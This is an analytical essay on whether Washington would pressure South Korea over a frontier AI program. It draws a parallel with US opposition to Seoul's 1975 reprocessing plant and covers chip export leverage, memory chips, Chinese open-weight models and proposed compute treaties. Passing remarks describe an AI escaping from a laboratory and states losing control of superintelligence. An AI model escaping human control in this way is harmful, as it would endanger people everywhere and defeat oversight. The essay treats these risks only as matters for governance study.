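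South Korea could also withhold high-bandwidth memory, which Samsung and SK hynix make. These stacks of memory chips sit beside an AI processor and feed it data. Nvidia's AI processors cannot work without them, and the only other large supplier is the American company Micron. Lim argued that Seoul should use this strength to establish itself as a trusted partner and keep its access to the best models.

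Seoul would find it hard to use memory chips as a threat. Samsung and SK hynix are private companies that need Nvidia as a customer. Huang's brief resignation in November 2026 raised concerns about their memory business, according to Jie (2026) in *Jensen Huang’s return eases HBM uncertainty for Samsung, SK hynix*. Both companies also need American permission to bring advanced American equipment into their plants in China. In *Nvidia scandal raises export risks for Korean chipmakers*, Jo (2026) warned that they could face stricter compliance rules if American officials looked more closely at Nvidia's chip sales.

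South Korea could more easily use its chip industry as an inducement. SK hynix has considered investing up to $45 billion in New York, although the plan has met resistance there. Lee (2026) argues in *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* that Washington's own plans depend on South Korean chipmakers. New plants in the United States might earn Seoul goodwill, but they would also put some South Korean companies' chip production under American jurisdiction.

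Chinese open-weight models give South Korean developers another way to reduce their dependence on American companies. Between January and August 2026, accounts based in South Korea published 1,845 models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Rockbridge Network Korea, a think tank, found that 49.3 percent were adapted from Chinese models, 35.9 percent from American ones and 14.9 percent from South Korean ones. Alibaba's Qwen accounted for 46.8 percent. The Chinese share had been 1.2 percent in 2023 and 22 percent in 2025 (Lee 2026, *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models*).

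These figures count the modified models that South Korean developers have published, not how much people use them. An industry official told Lee that many were for lightweight experiments and everyday development work. Popular closed models such as Claude and GPT are not counted because developers cannot download them and publish their own versions, so the figures probably understate South Korean developers' use of American AI.

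Price is one reason for Qwen's popularity. The report found that output from Chinese models cost about one thirty-fourth as much as output from comparable top models, though the difference shrank to about fourfold over a full benchmark run. Developers can also keep using a downloaded model if its maker or a foreign government later cuts off access. But of 102 small and medium-sized companies in the think tank's survey, 80.2 percent worried that Chinese models could leak data. The industry official also warned that sanctions on one country's models, or a sudden change in licence terms, could disrupt businesses that had built services on those models.

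## Would Washington treat an ally's frontier AI program the same way?

The United States objected to South Korea's reprocessing plant in 1975, before it was built, but no American official is known to have objected to Seoul's 2026 proposal to build a frontier AI model on American chips. Washington can keep Nvidia's chips out of South Korea more easily than it could keep out the French reprocessing plant, but so far it has had little reason to try.

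### The conditions in 1975 and 2026

The South Korean case suggested six conditions under which pressure on an ally works. Washington also has to want to apply it, and its willingness depends on the harm it expects, the law it can cite and the cost to American firms.

| Condition | Reprocessing plant, 1975 | Frontier AI program, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm the patron sees | A bomb, and the neighbours' reaction to it | None stated in public |
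| Supply it can cut | A French plant, with France's help | Nvidia chips, by its own decision |
| Detection | Intelligence reports and French confirmation | Seoul publishes its plans |
| Dependence | Reactor credits, fuel, troops | Chips, the best models, troops |
| Other suppliers | France and Canada, which both cooperated | China, for models |
| Treaty or law | The NPT, which allowed the plant, and a disputed American veto | No treaty on models; American export law on chips |
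| Belief in the threat | Strong once the administration was ready to withdraw the credits | Strong since the June control on Anthropic's models |
| Substitute to offer | Help with reactor fuel and training | Access to American models |
| Cost to American firms | Reactor sales lost to France | A chip order of about $2.9 billion |

The biggest difference is the harm Washington sees. American officials argued that the plant would alarm South Korea's neighbours, but they are not known to have said the same about South Korean language models. If a South Korean company trained a model as good at finding software flaws as Mythos 5, however, Washington would have the same worry as in June, and it could not shut that model down with a letter to an American company.

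Washington can also act much faster now. In the 1970s American officials took about 17 months to get from their first suspicions to a decision on how hard to press. Rasser (2026) writes in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the June letter followed a 24-hour scramble, which began after Amazon's chief executive passed his researchers' findings to the treasury secretary. Unnamed White House officials said they had been considering controls for weeks. Rasser complains that the United States has no standard way of testing such findings. The slow process of 1975 at least gave South Korean officials time to argue, which nobody in Seoul had in June.

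Chips are a better target than the French plant was, because Washington can refuse an export licence without asking another government. But control over chips weakens with time. A bomb of a given design needs the same few kilograms of plutonium every year, whereas the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls to about a third each year as methods improve. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite that estimate. If the trend holds, the saving over four years is:

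3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81

In 2031, Seoul could then use chips it installed in 2027 to train a model that would have taken 81 times as much computation in 2027. If Washington stopped selling new chips, South Korea would fall further behind American developers, who would have the same methods and better hardware, but its models would not stay below any fixed level of ability for long. Chip sales therefore give Washington lasting leverage if it mainly wants to keep its lead, but it has to act early if it fears a particular capability.

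Washington could extend its control by changing the chips themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that chips could check their own location and require regular cryptographic permission to keep running, to stop smuggling to terrorists and hostile states. The permission requirement would also give Washington leverage over an ally that had already paid for its chips, much as supplying fuel for an ally's reactor does. The terms on which Seoul buys its 10,000 GPUs could matter as much as the number.

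Washington can detect South Korea's AI program more easily than it could detect Park's weapons program, because Park hid his work, while Seoul announces its AI budget. But the budget does not show what the developers will train their model to do. Washington faced a similar problem in 1975, when it knew about the plant but argued with Seoul about its purpose.

France and Canada both eventually helped Washington, but China, the main alternative supplier of AI models, is not inclined to. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as courting the rest of the world with open-source AI, and South Korean developers already build on Chinese models. These models still need chips, so they protect Seoul better against losing American models than against losing American hardware.

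Access to American models would be a good substitute for a South Korean model, because they would do most of the same work immediately, but Washington can take that access away. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), Nicholas Miller argues that the threat of sanctions deters a country only if it believes restraint will spare it. He points out that Iraq stayed under sanctions after dismantling its weapons programs, that Washington backed the air campaign that overthrew Libya's government eight years after Libya gave up its programs, and that Washington reimposed sanctions on Iran despite evidence that Iran was keeping to its nuclear deal. The June control had a similar defect, since no South Korean policy could have avoided it.

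### Objections to the comparison

Washington could ask South Korea to do without a reprocessing plant, which has very few uses. It could hardly ask a modern economy to give up AI, which is useful for almost everything, but it could ask an ally not to build superintelligence, usually defined as AI that is vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper against racing to build superintelligence, argues that a country can seek technological advantage in general without joining that race. South Korea similarly kept its nuclear power stations and gave up only the reprocessing plant.

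The hard part is deciding which AI work to restrict, because the same chips can train a customer-service model and a model that breaks into computers. Reprocessing, by contrast, requires a special building with heavy shielding. A rule for AI would have to depend on the amount of computation, or on tests of the finished model.

Another objection is that a model's weights, the parameters set by training, are easy to copy. Taiwan returned its American plutonium, but no government could prove that it had deleted every copy of a model. Hendrycks and colleagues describe dangerous models as "irreversibly proliferated" once anyone has published the weights. Pressure would therefore probably fail after training had finished. That would give Washington more reason to press early, while the chips were still on order, as it did in 1975 when it opposed a reprocessing plant before South Korea had a bomb.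 Washington would also worry about theft, since China or North Korea could gain a great deal by stealing a South Korean model.

Washington could put pressure on an ally over frontier models even though no treaty forbids them. The NPT did not forbid the French reprocessing plant either, and Washington found other means of pressure. Today it could use export law. Whether that law covers remote access to a model is unsettled, but the legal basis for controlling chips is much firmer because they are goods that cross a border.

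The lack of an AI treaty hurts both sides. Washington has no inspectors in South Korean data centres and no agreed rule to enforce, while Seoul cannot cite an equivalent of Article IV of the NPT, which recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy.

Finally, private companies lead in AI, whereas Park could cancel the French contract himself. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) divide the AI supply chain into 137 elements and warn that a government does not control an activity just because it happens in the country or the company has its headquarters there. Swiss companies are linked to nine of these elements, but only one involves production in Switzerland. The warning applies to South Korea's memory chips, which private companies make.

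Private ownership did not protect Anthropic's customers, though. It affects whom Washington has to pressure more than whether Washington can apply pressure. Seoul could sign long contracts with American firms and hope that they would lobby against a cutoff, but in June Anthropic obeyed first and negotiated afterwards.

### Would the great powers stop anyone who came close?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect powerful states to stop any rival that gets close to superintelligence. The rival could lose control of its AI, which would put everyone at risk, or keep control and perhaps gain a "strategic monopoly", meaning enough power to impose its will on every other state. Other states would start by spying on the project, then secretly damage its training runs, then attack its power and cooling systems through the internet, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. They argue that a government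 that expects this response will not try to build superintelligence. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the AI superpowers.

Part of this argument also applies to allies, since an AI that escaped from a South Korean laboratory would endanger Americans as much as one from a Chinese laboratory. But the three writers are mainly concerned with superpowers. They discuss keeping AI chips from terrorists and "small pariah states", and they would leave the most dangerous models with several "responsible states", presumably including South Korea. Their theory gives Washington a reason to stop an ally from pursuing superintelligence, but it does not explain why Washington would use sabotage when it could withhold chips.

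The theory also implies that China might attack a South Korean project. Washington would then have to decide whether its security guarantee covered an attack on a data centre. American officials could restrain Seoul before Beijing acted, for fear of being drawn into a conflict.

Critics doubt that such deterrence would be stable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats it as promising but warns of military escalation, and finds it implausible that sabotage could do more than slow AI progress. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers, only the threat of missiles would remain. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that governments would need red lines they could monitor, and leaders willing to carry out the threat. Security at AI companies would have to be good enough to keep out criminals but poor enough to let foreign governments in. These problems are serious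 between Washington and Beijing but matter much less between Washington and Seoul, because the United States can refuse an export licence without hacking into anything.

### Would Washington keep its allies supplied and dependent?

Others expect the United States to sell AI to its allies. Anton Leicht's *Import Imperatives* explains the thinking behind a report he wrote with three colleagues on how Washington could promote such exports. Under this approach, American firms gain customers who might otherwise have gone to China, Washington gains leverage, and allies get much better models than they could build for the same money.

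Allies may also have little choice about depending on foreign AI suppliers. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian foreign policy institute oiip, contrasts AI with oil, which a country can buy from many sellers. Some parts of the AI supply chain have only one or two suppliers and no substitute in the near future, so nearly every state can only choose how to manage its dependence.

Washington treated South Korea's nuclear industry in much this way, encouraging reactors while opposing enrichment and reprocessing. The industry prospered, but Seoul is still asking for permission to enrich uranium. This history is the best evidence for the "supply" view, but it also shows why an ally should read the terms carefully.

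Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, discusses a bargain in which allies keep supplying the United States with chips and get access to its frontier models in return. The bargain could fail because the United States might stop needing its allies once it had superintelligence. One remedy Forethought discusses is a kill switch that would let allies destroy American data centres if Washington broke the deal. It is hard to imagine Washington agreeing to this, given that in the 1970s it gave Seoul no say even over the American nuclear weapons on South Korean soil.

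### Could middle powers build together?

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power as a jurisdiction that has no frontier developer but has a large enough market, or enough regional or regulatory influence, to affect how companies use their models there. The June control made such countries more interested in having their own models. Hsiao (2026) reported the reaction within days in *US AI export crackdown on Anthropic sparks global push for sovereign AI*. In July, Saran (2026) argued in *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* that Britain could not rely on its allies.

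Even writers who sympathise with this goal do not recommend complete independence. Varela Sandoval, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026), in *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, argue for sovereign AI, but one of their four approaches is to specialise in a single part of the supply chain. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) advises middle powers not to cut themselves off from valuable partners, and says they cannot match the United States or China in every part of the technology. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2026) at Cambridge, which names South Korea among the countries with sovereign AI strategies, calls total self-reliance "an illusion".

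A joint program would spread the cost, and Washington would have to refuse chips to several allies at once to stop it. But the chips would still be American, and the partners might disagree about who should control the model and where to put the data centres, as Seoul and Washington disagreed about the site of a shared reprocessing plant. A group of middle powers would need stronger commitments from its members than South Korea had from France and Canada.

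Each of these views fits a different situation. Washington's response would depend mostly on how capable the ally's model is and on whether Washington has promised anyone else to limit that model.

### An ally some way behind the frontier

Washington will most likely keep selling chips to South Korea, since a model that trails the American ones does little harm and the sales help Nvidia. It would influence the program through the terms of the export licences. Hendrycks and colleagues propose licences that record each chip and its recipient, with exemptions for reliable buyers who report every resale or move. For an ally, this would resemble the nuclear agreements under which South Korea promised to use American uranium only for peaceful purposes. Washington's main concern would be that the chips, or the models trained on them, might end up in China.

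Seoul could accept such conditions without giving up much. It would gain more by bargaining over what happens in a dispute, such as notice before any cutoff and a promise that chips already delivered will keep working. Rasser wants Congress to create an agency that would review the security of frontier models and eventually recognise the reviews of allied governments. South Korea has good reason to support this, because its own tests could then count as evidence in Washington. It could also keep developing models as insurance. Ha Jung-woo, vice chairman of South Korea's AI strategy council, said in August that the country had to maintain its own ability to make frontier models, whichever program provided it, Nam reported.

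### An ally close to the frontier

If, in a few years, a South Korean model could find software flaws as well as the best American models, Washington would lose its most convenient form of pressure, because cutting off American models would do little harm. Such a model is unlikely with 10,000 GPUs, but Nvidia has promised South Korean buyers more than 260,000. Washington could still delay South Korea's access to the next generation of chips. It could also make new licences conditional on protecting the model from theft, limiting who may use it, and giving American testers access before release, as it already asks American developers to do.

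Washington seems more likely to bargain over an ally's frontier AI program than to try to end it. Japan got better nuclear terms than South Korea partly because it already had a reprocessing plant. If Washington writes rules for allied AI in the 2030s, countries that already have frontier models may again get better terms than those that waited. Seoul therefore has a reason to build one quickly, and American officials who have drawn the same lesson have a reason to slow chip shipments before it does.

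The bargain could fail if South Korea published the weights of a dangerous model or let someone steal them. South Korea could make both less likely by keeping its best weights private and inviting American security experts to inspect its defences. Seoul's offer to allow American inspections did not save the French plant, but a similar offer would be more useful today if Washington cared only about who else could use the model, not about South Korea having it.

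### An ally near a capability that Washington and Beijing have agreed to restrict

No agreement, including the recent ones between the United States and China, limits what AI a country may train. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but it was unclear which incidents would count (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese account of the talks mentioned jointly preventing the misuse of AI (Stan, 2026, *‘Always under human control’*). In November, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reported a further understanding about military decisions.

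In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, written shortly before the September summit, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on its worst dangers. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest alone could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of voluntary pauses because militaries want the capabilities a pause would forbid and neither side could verify that the other had stopped.

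The most detailed plan comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that campaigns against building superintelligence. They admit that the political will for it does not exist. Under the plan, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Anyone with more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored buildings. Governments would also restrict research into more efficient methods.

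South Korea's planned program would break these limits almost immediately. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and developers typically get about 40 percent of that in training. Even if Seoul's 10,000 newer chips were no faster than H100s, they would reach the limit in three days:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

10²⁴ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁸) = 250,000 seconds, or about 3 days

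Under such an agreement, a South Korean program would be a problem for both the United States and China. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only those two powers stopped, the next country would catch up with them in perhaps a couple of years. The two powers would first offer other states security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. Reluctant states would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition would "suppress" remaining projects if it had to, by means the plan leaves partly open.

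Of the three cases, this one is closest to 1975. Washington would see a definite harm, and it would have a rule to cite and the main alternative supplier on its side. It would also be protecting its relations with Beijing, as Taliaferro argues it was in the 1970s. Washington would probably begin by stopping chip deliveries, and it would have little need to threaten the security guarantee.

Seoul could fairly complain about the proposed limit. It applies to new training, so the United States and China could keep using models they had already trained far beyond it, while South Korea would have to stay below it. The NPT divided countries in a similar way, according to whether they had tested a bomb before 1967. An elected South Korean government would find it hard to accept such an arrangement quietly.

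South Korea would have more to bargain with than Park had if it acted early. Under the plan, the United States and China would run the agreement through a council, which could admit other states with particular leverage over AI development. South Korea makes much of the memory that AI chips need, and inspectors would want its companies' help in counting new chips. In return for that help, Seoul could ask for a seat on the council and guaranteed access to the best permitted models. Its position would be much weaker if it waited until the two powers had settled the terms and then asked for an exception.
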